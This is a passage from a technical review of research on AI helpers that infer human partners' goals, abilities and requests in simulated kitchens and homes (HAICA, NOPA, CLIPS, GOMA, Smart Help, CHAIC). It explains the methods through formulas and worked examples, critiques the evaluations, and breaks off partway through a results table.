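Suppose the partner is equally likely to want an onion or a plate, and takes a step that fits only the onion. If the model gives the fitting action a probability of 0.9 and each of the five others 0.02, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the onion to 98%. HAICA, by design, then lowers this to 87%. If the next step fits only the plate, the probability of the onion drops to 19%, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would return it to 50%. The cook can therefore respond quickly when its partner changes plans, but a single misleading step can also reverse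 its inference.

The inferred intention then alters the cook's own through a process the researchers call belief resonance:

new probability = own probability + K × (partner's probability − own probability)

K is the cook's susceptibility, from 0 (ignores the partner) to 1 (adopts the partner's intentions completely). Suppose a cook is equally inclined to fetch a tomato or a plate, and is 90% sure that its partner is fetching a plate. With K = 0.4, its own probability of fetching a plate rises from 0.5 to 0.66. It then checks what is possible, so if the partner is blocking the way to the plates, it fetches a tomato instead.

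This check has to come last, because when the researchers applied the partner's influence after it, cooks with high susceptibility often chose things they couldn't do. In three of the five kitchens, most pairs completed no orders if either cook's susceptibility was above 0.5.

Resonance makes a cook more likely to do what its partner is doing, while Knott and colleagues' partner avoids the job its teammate is already doing. Copying a partner's goals makes sense because two cooks usually want to make the same soup, but copying its intentions can lead both to fetch a plate when only one is needed.

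### Results in five kitchens

Pöppel and colleagues tested pairs of HAICA cooks in simulation, without human participants. For each kitchen, they tried every pair of susceptibility values in steps of 0.1, then compared cooks using the best pair with cooks that had no resonance.

| Kitchen | Layout | Benefit when both cooks knew the orders | Benefit when only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Cooks are separated but share two pots | Very small | Yes |
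| Spacious | Either cook could work alone | Very small | Yes |
| Cramped | Cooks can block each other | None | Yes |
| Ring | Cooks block each other even more easily | None | Yes |
| Forced | One cook has the ingredients, the other the pots | None | No |

When both cooks knew the orders, resonance made almost no difference. In the asymmetric kitchen, for example, the average reward rose from 268.5 to 270.5, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure. Even that gain may overstate the benefit, because the best of many combinations will often look slightly better by chance.

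When only one cook knew which soups to make, the pair performed worse, but resonance made up most of the loss. The best pairs had an informed cook with a susceptibility of 0 or 0.1 and an uninformed one with a value between 0.2 and 0.9. If both were highly susceptible, each tried to follow the other and the pair did badly. In the forced kitchen, resonance didn't help, perhaps because the layout left the cooks little choice about what to do.

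This result is useful for a helper that doesn't know what a person wants to cook. But the uninformed cook only had to choose between two soups, and its partner ran the same program, so a person would be harder to predict.

### Comparison with inferring a full task allocation

Unlike a Bayesian Delegation chef, a HAICA cook infers only what its partner intends to do and doesn't consider which combinations of jobs work well together. Knott and colleagues' partner agent can plan for the team, but it bases that plan on a single guess about what the helper is doing.

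Pöppel and colleagues compared HAICA with Bayesian Delegation using Wang and colleagues' three kitchens and three recipes. The last two rows show Bayesian Delegation when it simulates less before each move.

| Cooks | Average steps | Finished within 100 steps | Computing time per step, both cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAICA without resonance | 71.4 | 76% | 0.02 seconds |
| HAICA with the best susceptibility values | 60.8 | 89% | 0.02 seconds |
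| Bayesian Delegation | 36.5 | 92% | 56 seconds |
| Bayesian Delegation, less simulation | 51.0 | 86% | 1.3 seconds |
| Bayesian Delegation, minimal simulation | 77.1 | 53% | 0.3 seconds |

HAICA ran thousands of times faster but took many more steps. Its cooks often got stuck in a version of the deadlock that Bayesian Delegation helps to break. One cook held the lettuce and the other held the plate. Each put its object down for the other to use, then picked one up again. The researchers had to add a penalty for picking up an object right after putting it down.

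The comparison also suggests that Bayesian Delegation can run faster than it did with its original settings. With less simulation, each chef needed a little over half a second per move, and the pair still took about ten fewer steps than the best HAICA pairs. That might be fast enough for a patient human partner, but nobody tested it with one.

### What an adaptive partner could teach a helper

A helper that learns with a partner that never adapts to it can still learn to recognise a slow cook, keep out of the way and take over neglected jobs. But it has little reason to learn to signal its plans, and the same is true of a helper paired with the resident in Watch-And-Help.

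With an adaptive partner, the helper could claim the plating by picking up a plate early. It could also learn when to lead, when to wait, and how to test what its partner is willing to do. These skills might have helped in the wine-glass conflict, where the simulated resident never changed its approach.

Neither 2021 study shows that helpers learn to influence their partners. Knott and colleagues' partner reacts to what the helper is carrying, so a helper could have learned to claim jobs through what it carried. But they didn't compare otherwise identical partners with and without this ability, and their tests measured whether a helper could cope with a partner, not whether it could influence one. Pöppel and colleagues modeled cooks that adapt to each other but didn't train a helper with them.

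In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues modelled people as gradually learning what a robot can do. Their robot could choose between showing a person its abilities and taking the best action given what the person already knew. In an experiment with people, teams did better with this robot than with one that assumed people would adapt completely.

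A helper may also learn more about its partner when it can influence what the partner does. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained Overcooked helpers with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The helpers' internal memory contained much more information about the partner's speed when they could choose the partner's job than when they couldn't. But these helpers could switch the partner's job with a direct command, which is much easier than influencing a person.

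The closest test of the question came five years after the two kitchen studies. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained partners to adapt to cooks who always made one of three recipes. These partners learned to wait and see which recipe the other cook chose. A helper then trained with them learned to choose a recipe first, and did so in 80% of episodes. Helpers trained with their original methods did so in 23% to 46%.

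When some partners could make only certain recipes, the helper learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how the partner reacted. The partner typically fetched the matching ingredient after 12 steps if it could make that recipe, and after 29 if it couldn't.

Training with adaptive partners raised the helper's success rate with new adaptive partners from 63% to 82%. Five other helper designs also improved, by 20 to 57 percentage points. The new partners had the same kind of training as the old ones, which probably made them easier to work with than people would be.

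In tests with 25 people, the helper trained this way completed 80% of episodes, compared with 52% for a competitor. It also improved over successive episodes with the same person, while the competitor did not. The two helpers also differed in design, so training with adaptive partners may explain only part of the gap. The training partners had learned to adapt through practice, without explicit inverse planning, so the study doesn't show whether a partner that infers the helper's goals would teach it more.

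## Helping before the goal is certain, 2023

In Watch-And-Help, the helper sees the resident do a whole chore before it has to help. A real assistant would rarely get such a demonstration. Puig and colleagues removed it in a 2023 version called Online Watch-And-Help, where the helper has to work out the goal while the chore is under way. In their method, NOPA (neurally-guided online probabilistic assistance), the helper uses inverse planning to infer the goal. The simulated resident uses the same planner as in Watch-And-Help and still infers nothing about its helper.

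### What the helper has to work out

Nobody tells the helper which chore the resident is doing, or even that there are only five kinds.

| Chore | What the resident wants | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | One to three plates, with as many forks and as many glasses of one kind, on the kitchen table or coffee table | 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | Three to seven items, in any mix of plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
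| Stock the fridge | Three to seven items, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | One to three salmon, with as many apples and as many cupcakes or puddings, on the kitchen table, coffee table or stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and crisps on the coffee table | 1 |

A single action is usually consistent with many of these goals. If the resident picks up a fork, 217 of the 661 goals remain possible: all 12 table settings and the 205 dishwasher loads that include a fork. After a second fork, 133 remain. The helper may also know what the resident needs but not where it should go, or know where but not how many items to bring.

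The task is easier than the original in one respect. Both agents know where everything in the apartment is, so the resident can walk straight to what it needs instead of searching for it. This makes its movements easier to interpret.

### Proposing goals and rejecting them

Planning for all 661 goals at every step would be slow, so NOPA considers only a few at a time:

1. A neural network compares the apartment now with how it looked at the start and proposes 20 goals.
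2. For each proposal, the helper runs the resident's planner to predict what the resident would do over the next 15 steps.
3. Each time the resident acts, the helper drops every proposal whose predicted plan does not include that action.
4. When no proposals remain, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new goals.

Several of the 20 proposals may be the same goal. Duplicates are useful because the planner's search involves chance, so it can predict different routes to the same goal. The helper then estimates the probability that the resident needs something, such as a plate on the kitchen table, from the share of surviving proposals that include it.

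The network learned from episodes in which the resident worked alone. Puig and colleagues gave it only the first and current states, because a helper changes the order of events and a network trained on whole sequences might then perform poorly. But this input seems to record what has moved and not who moved it, so if the helper puts a plate on the table by mistake, the network may infer that the resident wants plates there. Checking proposals against the resident's own actions should catch some of these errors.

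In one example, the resident is setting the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the resident walks towards the dishwasher, and the helper drops proposals involving apples and salmon, which are nearby but not in the dishwasher. At step 8 the resident takes a fork. Since the fork apparently comes from the dishwasher, the resident is unlikely to be loading the dishwasher, and the helper becomes confident that the goal is to set a table for at least one person. The helper, which has stood still until now, goes to fetch a plate at the next step. At step 10 the resident heads for the kitchen table, which settles the location. The helper works out the number of place settings later, as the resident collects more items.

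### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Ordinary Bayesian updating would make a goal less probable after an action that fits it badly, but would not rule it out. NOPA either keeps a goal or rules it out. Suppose 12 of the 20 proposals are to set the table and 8 are to load the dishwasher. The resident is setting the table but takes one absent-minded step towards the dishwasher, then turns back. For the Bayesian update, assume as before that a resident steps the right way with probability 0.88 and the wrong way with probability 0.12.

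| What the resident does | Probability of setting the table, with rejection | With a graded update |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One step towards the dishwasher | 0 | 0.17 |
| One step towards the table | No proposals left, so the network makes 20 new ones | 0.60 |
| Another step towards the table | Depends on the new proposals | 0.92 |

Here the helper recovers quickly because the second step eliminates the remaining proposals. It would do worse if the resident next picked up a fork, an action that fits both chores. The dishwasher proposals would remain, and the helper would treat loading the dishwasher as certain until the resident did something that contradicted it or the 15 steps ran out.

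With rejection, the helper needs only one predicted plan per proposal, rather than a value for every action the resident might have taken, and the researchers don't have to choose a rationality parameter β. They can still make the predicted resident more or less competent by changing how much its planner searches.

An earlier method keeps the planner and still uses graded weights. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) also predicts actions with a planner whose search is limited. The method lowers the weight of guesses that fit badly, periodically removes the weakest ones, and can restore a discarded goal if it becomes plausible again. It also handles mistaken plans better than the softmax rule. In one maze, the actor had to turn back for a second key. The method's probabilities had a correlation of 0.99 with the judgements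 of eight people, compared with 0.80 for a softmax model. The softmax model treated turning back as a series of slips and kept favouring the wrong goal.

People may also propose a few goals and then filter them. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word. After seeing "i" placed on "nk", an observer might think of "pink". If a "t" then goes on the "p", "pink" becomes much less likely, because someone spelling it would not bury a letter they need. A model that proposed words from the letters already stacked, then weighted them by how well they explained the moves, had an overlap of about 0.35 with people's guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Exact inference over every possible word reached 0.31, and the guesses of two groups of people overlapped by 0.44.

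The best match came from a version that kept only two guesses at a time. The differences between models are small, but they suggest that considering a few candidates reasonably describes how people do it, as well as saving computation. The study used graded weights, so it doesn't support all-or-nothing rejection. Puig and colleagues did not compare NOPA's guesses with those of people watching the same resident.

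### Deciding what is worth doing

Once it has a set of proposals, the helper looks for a useful subgoal. It considers everything in the proposed goals, everything that happens along the way in the predicted plans, and everything that was true at the start. For each subgoal e, it calculates:

V(e) = w_r × p(e) × max(L_M(e) − L_H(e), 0) − w_c × L_H(e) − w_m × (extra changes to the apartment)

Here p(e) is the probability that the resident needs the subgoal, L_M(e) is the number of steps until the resident would achieve it, and L_H(e) is the number the helper would take. The first term is the expected number of steps saved, the second penalises the helper's own effort, and the third penalises leaving things out of place. Puig and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 1 and 5.

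Suppose the resident would put a plate on the table in 100 steps, the helper could do it in 12, and this would change one object's position. The value is then 88p − 12 − 5, or 88p − 17. At a probability of 0.9 this is about 62, and at 0.3 it is about 9. Leaving everything as it is has a value of 0, so helping is worthwhile only when the probability is above about 0.19. If all 20 proposals are still being considered, four that include the plate are enough for the helper to fetch it.

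The 100 steps in this example are a default, which the helper uses when a subgoal appears only in the final goal. If the subgoal appears in a predicted plan, the helper instead uses the step at which it appears, which is at most 15. The default is probably too long for many chores. In *MindZero*, a later study that reuses this part of NOPA, people working alone on four of the benchmark's chores averaged 70 steps or fewer on three of them. If the true figure for the plate were 50 steps, the helper should act only at a probability above 0.45. The default therefore makes the helper act at too low a probability on subgoals the resident won't reach soon.

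The opposite happens with jobs the resident is about to do. Even when the helper is certain that the resident needs the plate, putting it out within the 15-step window is worthwhile only if the helper can do it in four steps or fewer. The helper also uses the earliest time in any surviving proposal, so if even one has the resident placing the plate within 12 steps, a 12-step trip has no value. Under these rules, the resident does the next job and the helper takes a later one.

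### Handing things over and putting them back

Because the helper considers intermediate steps as well as final goals, it can help before it knows where something belongs. Suppose the resident is holding a plate at step 13 in every proposal, then puts it on the kitchen table at step 15 in half of them and on the coffee table in the other half. The helper could hand over a plate in 3 steps or put one on the kitchen table in 8. Handing it over is worth (13 − 3) − 3 − 5, or 2, while putting it on the kitchen table is worth 0.5 × (15 − 8) − 8 − 5, or −9.5. The helper therefore gives the plate to the resident, who knows where it goes.

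Puig and colleagues present this as the general response to an uncertain location, but their formula does not always produce it. If the two tables appeared only in the final goals, the helper would use the 100-step default, and guessing the kitchen table would be worth 0.5 × (100 − 8) − 8 − 5, or 33. The helper would then guess, even though it would be wrong half the time.

Handing over an object can also save time when the location is certain. In one episode, the resident was standing next to the fridge, and the helper handed the resident an apple to put inside.

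The same formula lets the helper tidy up. In another episode, it was holding a fork when the resident put down the last one needed, so it returned the fork to where it came from. This saves the resident no time, and the helper does it only because the formula penalizes extra changes to the apartment. Undoing one change is worth 5 points minus the number of steps it takes, so the helper returns an object only when the right place is within four steps.

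### Results with the simulated resident

The researchers trained the network on either 6,000 or 300 episodes from five apartments. They tested the helpers on 100 episodes in two new apartments, running each episode three times.

| Helper | How it chooses what to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NOPA | As described above | Highest speedup of the helpers that did not know the goal |
| Single guess | Plans for the network's most probable goal | Lower speedup, especially after only 300 training episodes |
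| Majority vote | Infers goals as NOPA does, plans for each, and takes the most common first action | Lower speedup |
| No goal inference | Picks the subgoal most common to 20 random goals | Low speedup |
| Random goal | Plans for one goal chosen at random | Lower speedup |
| NOPA with random proposals | Replaces the network's proposals with random ones | Much less accurate about the goal |
| NOPA without inverse planning | Keeps proposals whatever the resident does | Significantly lower speedup |

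The majority-vote helper infers goals in the same way as NOPA, so the difference in their scores must come from how they choose subgoals. The single-guess helper differs from NOPA in both goal inference and subgoal choice, so its lower score doesn't show which matters more.

Inverse planning helped mainly early in the chore. Without it, the helper took much longer to infer the goal accurately, probably because the network learns most from objects that have moved, and nothing has moved at the start. A resident walking towards the dishwasher has changed very little in the apartment, but the walk already rules out many plans.

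A helper that knew the true goal from the start had a speedup of 1.29. Two equally fast workers who split a chore evenly would have a speedup of 1. The average could be higher because the helper often starts closer to some of the objects, or because the resident's planner wastes steps when it works alone, which would inflate every helper's score.

### A helper that shares its partner's planner

The main weakness of these results is that the same planner controls the simulated resident, predicts what the resident will do, and generated the network's training episodes. NOPA therefore never has to interpret a simulated resident who plans differently than it expects. The planning helpers in Watch-And-Help had the same advantage, as did Fern and colleagues' helper with simulated users, but NOPA depends on it more because it uses the planner to rule out goals.

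Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from reflected waves call this an inverse crime, meaning that the same model is used to create artificial data and to interpret it. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, describes a textbook's warning that such tests can be trivial, then partly defends them. In one of his examples, a single measurement of a reflected wave fits infinitely many positions of a mirror, even when the model is exactly right. The test is useful there because it reveals an ambiguity that a better model couldn't remove. Similarly, if NOPA can't distinguish two chores while using the resident's own planner, the resident's actions probably don't contain enough information yet. If NOPA can distinguish them, the test doesn't show whether it could do so with anyone else.

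Rejecting proposals makes a mismatch more harmful. Suppose a person does something at one step in ten that the predicted plan for their true goal doesn't include. If these departures are independent, the helper has only a 21% chance of keeping a correct proposal through all 15 steps. At one step in fifty, the chance is 74%. Some departures are harmless, since an action counts as a match wherever it appears in the predicted plan, and new proposals can restore the right goal. But a person who stops to wipe the counter, which the simulated resident never does, could lead the helper to discard a correct guess.

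In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied what happens when a program infers someone's preferences using a slightly wrong model of their behaviour. They proved that a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, make the inference badly wrong. Under assumptions that rule out such contrived cases, the expected error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model. But their measure of model error becomes infinite if the person does something the model treats as impossible, so the guarantee isn't useful for this rule, which gives such actions a probability of zero.

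In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied the problem directly by changing the actor's planner while keeping the observer's the same. They used two small tasks. In one, the actor wanted one of three gems behind locked doors, and in the other it was spelling one of five words with blocks. The table shows how often their method ranked the true goal first about three-quarters of the way through.

| Who was acting | Gems | Words |
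|---|---|---|
| The planner that the method assumed | 73% | 87% |
| A planner that always found the best route | 80% | 80% |
| A planner that gave up searching sooner | 53% | 70% |
| An agent following the softmax rule | 58% | 82% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

A mismatch did not always hurt performance. On the gems task, the method did slightly better with people than with its own planner, probably because people made fewer wasteful moves. On the words task, it did worse with people. It did worst with the planner that searched less and behaved more randomly. These results are encouraging for inverse planning in general, but the method used graded weights and had at most five goals to choose from. Nobody ran the same test on NOPA, although a resident with a different planner would have been much easier to arrange than a trial with people.

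### The trial with people

Puig and colleagues also tested NOPA with people, which avoids the shared planner. Ten participants who had never used the system controlled the resident in 40 trials, based on 10 of the 100 test episodes. They worked alone or with one of three helpers (NOPA, the single-guess helper or the random-goal helper) and did not know which helper they had. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated resident. NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the planner (p = 0.40).

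This is good evidence that NOPA does not need an exact copy of its partner's planner to work, but weaker evidence that the shared planner made no difference. The test statistic implies a 90% interval from about −0.3 to 0.85 standard deviations, so the effect could still be large. The 40 trials also covered ten episodes and four conditions. If the researchers spread them evenly, each episode had one solo run and one run with each helper, so one slow player could noticeably change a speedup.

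The trial didn't include the most important comparison here, a version of NOPA without inverse planning. Inverse planning clearly improved the results with the simulated resident, but in that case it had the right planner. With people, NOPA could have beaten the single-guess helper because it considers several goals and chooses subgoals more carefully, even if using inverse planning to reject proposals did little good or some harm.

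The speedup could also hide poorer inference of people's goals. People might notice that the helper is fetching plates and leave the plates to it, making up for some of its mistakes. The researchers report how accurately NOPA inferred the simulated resident's goals over time, but not how accurately it inferred people's. The same trials could have provided those figures, along with a count of how often the helper rejected a person's true goal.

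MIT CSAIL's *Thesis Defense*, the announcement of Puig's doctoral defence, makes the broader claim that results with simulated humans are "indicative" of how helpers perform with real ones. The abstract of Puig Fernández's finished thesis says only that the work tested the helpers with real people. The two trials support the broader claim for ranking helpers that differ a lot, such as one that infers the goal and one that picks it at random. They give much less support for using the simulated resident to judge whether a particular way of inferring goals will work on people, because the resident was built from the same planner as the method under test.

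## Simulated people who speak or have physical limits, 2023–2024

NOPA's simulated resident never speaks, and it can reach every shelf and lift every object. A real person might ask for the forks, which leaves the helper less to guess, or might need help because the forks are out of reach. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups gave their simulated people speech or physical limits, so the helper had to interpret words as well as movements, or infer the person's abilities as well as their goals.

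### What a request reveals about a goal

The work on speech began in 2023 with *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, in which Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled an observer watching a person and a robot cooperate in a maze. The person wants one of four coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and begins by asking the robot for something.

For each gem, the model works out a joint plan for the person and the robot. It assumes that the request describes the robot's important jobs in that plan, such as handing over a key, and leaves out ordinary steps. GPT-3, a language model, estimates how likely the person would be to use those exact words for those jobs. Bayes' rule then combines the words with the moves:

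P(g | words, moves) ∝ P(g) × P(words | plan for g) × P(moves | plan for g)

In one maze, the person could reach the green gem without help. The red gem was nearer a red door, and the yellow and blue gems were nearer a blue one. A request for the robot to unlock the blue door therefore suggested that the person wanted the yellow or blue gem, before anyone had moved.

The researchers recruited 120 people to watch such scenes and showed the request to half of them. Before any movement, people who had seen the request gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, while the others gave it 0.23, about chance. By the end, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.94 and 0.92. The request mainly helped people infer the goal early, when a helper would benefit most from knowing it.

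The model's correlation with the judgements of people who saw the request was 0.97, but it fell to 0.87 when the model did not use the words of the request. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so the study tests how people interpret a request but not what they would ask for.

### Forks and knives for how many?

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, gave this ability to a helper. Their method, CLIPS, treats the person as someone who plans for both agents and then mentions part of the plan. In household tasks, it works like this:

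1. For each possible goal, the helper estimates how the two of them would finish the task.
2. It lists what the person might ask it to fetch, up to four objects at a time.
3. A language model scores how well the person's actual words fit each possible request.
4. The helper multiplies this score by the probability of the person's actions, again using the softmax rule.

In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. The 12 possible goals are to set one to four places with plates only, plates and cutlery, or plates, cutlery and bowls.

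A simplified calculation shows how the plates and the words together indicate what the person wants. Suppose the person never puts out an unwanted plate and is equally likely to ask for any combination of the kinds of object still missing. Someone who needs only forks and knives could ask for forks, knives or both, so each request has a probability of 1/3. Someone who also needs bowls has seven possible requests, so each has a probability of 1/7.

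| What the person wants | After three plates | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Plates for three | 0.17 | 0 |
| Plates for four | 0.17 | 0 |
| Plates and cutlery for three | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Plates and cutlery for four | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Plates, cutlery and bowls for three | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Plates, cutlery and bowls for four | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The helper assigns only a 49% probability to the exact goal, but every remaining goal needs at least three forks and three knives, so it can start fetching those. The chance that the person needs a fourth fork is about 31%. Because the person didn't mention bowls, the helper considers them less likely to be needed, but it doesn't rule them out, since the person may ask for them later. The person makes a second request in ten of the 25 household problems.

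A helper using this method must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. If it has been standing still and interprets this as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person's goal requires no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier models of cooperation, including Wang and colleagues' chefs, can make this mistake. CLIPS updates its probabilities only on what the person says and does.

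### What speech added in VirtualHome

Each of the 25 problems involved setting a table, preparing food or serving drinks, and had 6 or 12 possible goals. The last two columns of the table give each helper's results as a multiple of CLIPS's, so 1.33 means 33% more.

| Helper | Probability of the true goal | Precision of its help | Recall of its help | Steps | Person's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
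| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Literal reading of the request | Not applicable | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 | 1.54 |

CLIPS reduced the person's effort by roughly 25% to 35% compared with the other helpers. Its recall was perfect even though its estimate of the goal was often uncertain, because it averages over the possible goals when choosing what to do. A version that sampled one goal from the same probabilities and pursued only that goal had a recall of 0.65 and left the person with a third more work.

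The advantage of speech depended on how the researchers ran the test. The helpers in the table stopped updating their beliefs after the last request. When they kept updating, the helper that used only actions took only 3% more steps than CLIPS does in the table. CLIPS took 12% more steps than it does in the table, because in one problem it and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other. Excluding that problem, it did slightly better than before. In these small problems, the helper could have learned most of what the person said by watching a little longer.

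The researchers wrote the simulated person's opening moves and requests, and a program controlled the person after that. The program followed a prepared plan and made a new joint plan if the old one became impossible. It also weighed whether the helper was following a joint plan for the true goal or acting at random. If random behaviour became ten times as likely as the joint plan, the simulated person worked alone. The program judged only whether the helper was being useful, not what the helper thought the goal was.

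Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with human judgements only in the gem mazes, not in VirtualHome. In the mazes, 100 participants guessed the person's goal and chose how the robot should help. Their answers correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. CLIPS gave the true goal a slightly higher probability than participants did (0.74 against 0.67). This is good evidence that the method interprets requests much as people do in a small world with four goals. No real person worked with the helper in either setting.

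The household version also required the researchers to decide which actions a person would mention and to derive the cost estimates by hand. CLIPS checks every possible goal, which would be slow with NOPA's 661 goals. Like Fern and colleagues' helper, CLIPS also assigns no value to asking a question, such as "How many?"

### A helper that chooses what to say

Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, let the helper speak. At each step it can share a fact, ask for one or say nothing. It keeps track of what the person probably wants, using the approach from the 2023 onlooker study, and of what the person has probably seen. It then estimates how much a fact would change the person's plan:

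value of telling = Σ p_after(a) × ln(p_after(a) / p_before(a)) − C

The sum runs over the person's possible next actions, p_before and p_after are their probabilities before and after hearing the fact, and C is the penalty for speaking. The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

Suppose the person needs a plate, is equally likely to look in any of four places, and will go straight to the coffee table if told it's there. The divergence is ln 4, or 1.39. With a penalty of 0.5 for speaking, telling them has a net value of 0.89. If the person was already 90% likely to go to the coffee table, the divergence is only 0.11, so the helper stays silent. It also stays silent about a wine glass the person doesn't need, because knowing where it is wouldn't change the person's plan. The helper does the same calculation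 for its own plan to decide whether to ask a question.

The formula rewards changing a plan, whether or not the new plan is better. If a person is about to find a plate in the nearest cupboard, telling them about another plate across the apartment might change their plan for the worse. The researchers call the formula a proxy because the effect of a remark on the whole task is hard to calculate. The formula probably works well when each fact is true and the person would otherwise have to search.

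In VirtualHome, the simulated person uses the planner from Watch-And-Help, but also asks for help with a random selection of its goal predicates and answers the helper's questions. Real people would probably choose less randomly, for example by asking for whatever is hard to find or closer to the helper. A helper tested only with this simulated person cannot benefit from such patterns.

The researchers ran each of 25 scenarios three times, covering four kinds of chore in five apartments. With GOMA, the pair needed 20 steps on average, a speedup of 0.56. CoELA, a helper controlled by a language model, spoke about three times per episode but reported only on its own search. When asked to find a fork, it would later say it had found one, but it didn't mention anything the person was looking for. Another helper shared random facts about objects the person hadn't located. It spoke more than five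 times per episode and did slightly better than a silent helper, because some of the facts happened to be useful.

In a version of Overcooked where the cooks were in separate rooms and finished food went cold, the simulated person used Wang and colleagues' planner. Helpers were scored on steps, messages and cold food, with lower scores being better. GOMA scored 58, a silent helper scored 65, and a helper that gave updates and asked for progress reports on a fixed schedule scored 72.

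Twelve people then took the simulated person's place in VirtualHome. Each completed five trials, one alone and one with each of the four helpers. GOMA again produced the largest speedup and received the best ratings. But the helper that shared random facts no longer did better than the silent one, because participants stopped paying attention to it, whereas the simulated person had continued to use whatever it heard. A helper trained with this simulated person could learn that extra remarks do no harm, unless its designers penalize each remark enough.

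Participants also thought that only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals in the same way. They could tell what GOMA had inferred because it talked about things they needed.

This study is small for comparing five conditions. Each condition had 12 trials and each of the 20 scenarios had three, so no scenario appeared in all five conditions. Some of the differences in speedup could come from easier scenarios. The change in how people treated the talkative helper is more convincing, because they also rated it as talking too much.

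### When the partner cannot do everything

A helper that assumes its partner can do anything may misread what the partner wants. If someone takes a mug from a low shelf and ignores a closer one on a high shelf, they may prefer the low mug or be unable to reach the high one. Inverse planning could consider goals and capabilities together:

P(g, c | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(c) × P(a₁ | s₁, g, c) × P(a₂ | s₂, g, c) × …

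Here c is what the person can do. The helper would need a plan for every combination of goal and capability, so five goals and seven kinds of capability would require 35 plans.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Help*, addressed the same problem with a trained neural network instead. Their simulated person works in a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a 3D home simulator, and has six capability scores, which cover how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and whether it can open, close, turn on and turn off objects. The last four abilities are all-or-nothing, and the action fails if the score is below 0.5. Each simulated person has at most one limitation. In testing, the researchers set the limited ability to its lowest level, so a person with a weight limit could not lift even a potato.

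A scripted expert planner, which had complete information about the kitchen, controlled the simulated person. The person heated a potato, made coffee or put food away, one step at a time. One network learned to recognise the person's current goal and limits from about 60,000 short recordings in which the researchers had labelled both. A second network used the goal and limits to choose how to help.

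The researchers wanted the helper to respect people's feelings by leaving them to do what they can, so they represented those feelings as a fixed penalty for unneeded help. The helper gains 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if the person could have done it alone. If we ignore the small penalty for each step, the helper should act whenever it estimates a more than one-in-three chance that the person can't manage.

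| Helper | Tasks finished | Share of its help that was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7% | 0.05 |
| Trained without information about capability | 37% | 0.38 |
| Trained with it | 42% | 0.41 |
| More training, no penalty | 49% | 0.46 |
| More training, with the penalty | 48% | 0.50 |
| Planner that knows the true goal | 59% | 0.61 |

Information about capability helped a little, and the penalty slightly reduced unnecessary help without making the helper much less successful. But a helper trained with the penalty from the start finished only 18% of tasks, apparently because it learned to avoid helping before it learned how to help.

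The planner that knew the true goal did best on both measures without considering capability. This may be because a person who can't open the microwave stays stuck on that goal, so a helper that works on the person's current goal is often doing what the person can't. The last column needs some caution because several helpers score higher than their success rate, which should be impossible under the paper's formula, since failed tasks count as zero.

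The test also left out every combination of task and limitation in which the person could finish the task alone, so it can't show whether the helper would avoid interfering when someone needs no help.

### Limits the helper has to see

In Smart Help, the helper receives a list of the objects and people in view, including whether the person's last action succeeded. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, made the problem harder by giving the helper camera images. Their benchmark, CHAIC, has four kinds of simulated partner with limits:

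- A child can reach no higher than 1.5 metres.
- A wheelchair user can reach between 0.25 and 1.5 metres, and furniture can block the way.
- A person walking a bicycle moves slowly and has a child with them who may run off.
- A frail person has one-sixth of the usual strength.

An action beyond a partner's limits may still succeed, with this probability:

P(success) = exp(−δ/a) / b

Here δ is how far the action exceeds the limit, and a and b are constants. If a were 0.2 metres and b were 2, for example, the child would succeed 18% of the time with an object 0.2 metres too high, and 7% of the time at 0.4 metres. One successful grab therefore doesn't prove that the partner can manage easily. If an object is both too high and too heavy, the two probabilities multiply.

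Handwritten rules control the partner. It explores, collects a container if there is plenty of time, picks up the nearest object it wants and delivers what it has before time runs out. The main helper uses a video model to recognise actions such as a failed attempt to pick something up, and GPT-4 to decide what to do next. The table shows the share of wanted objects that the pair delivered in the eight tasks.

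| Task | Partner alone | Helper that follows rules | GPT-4 helper | Helper that knows the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Child, objects up high | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
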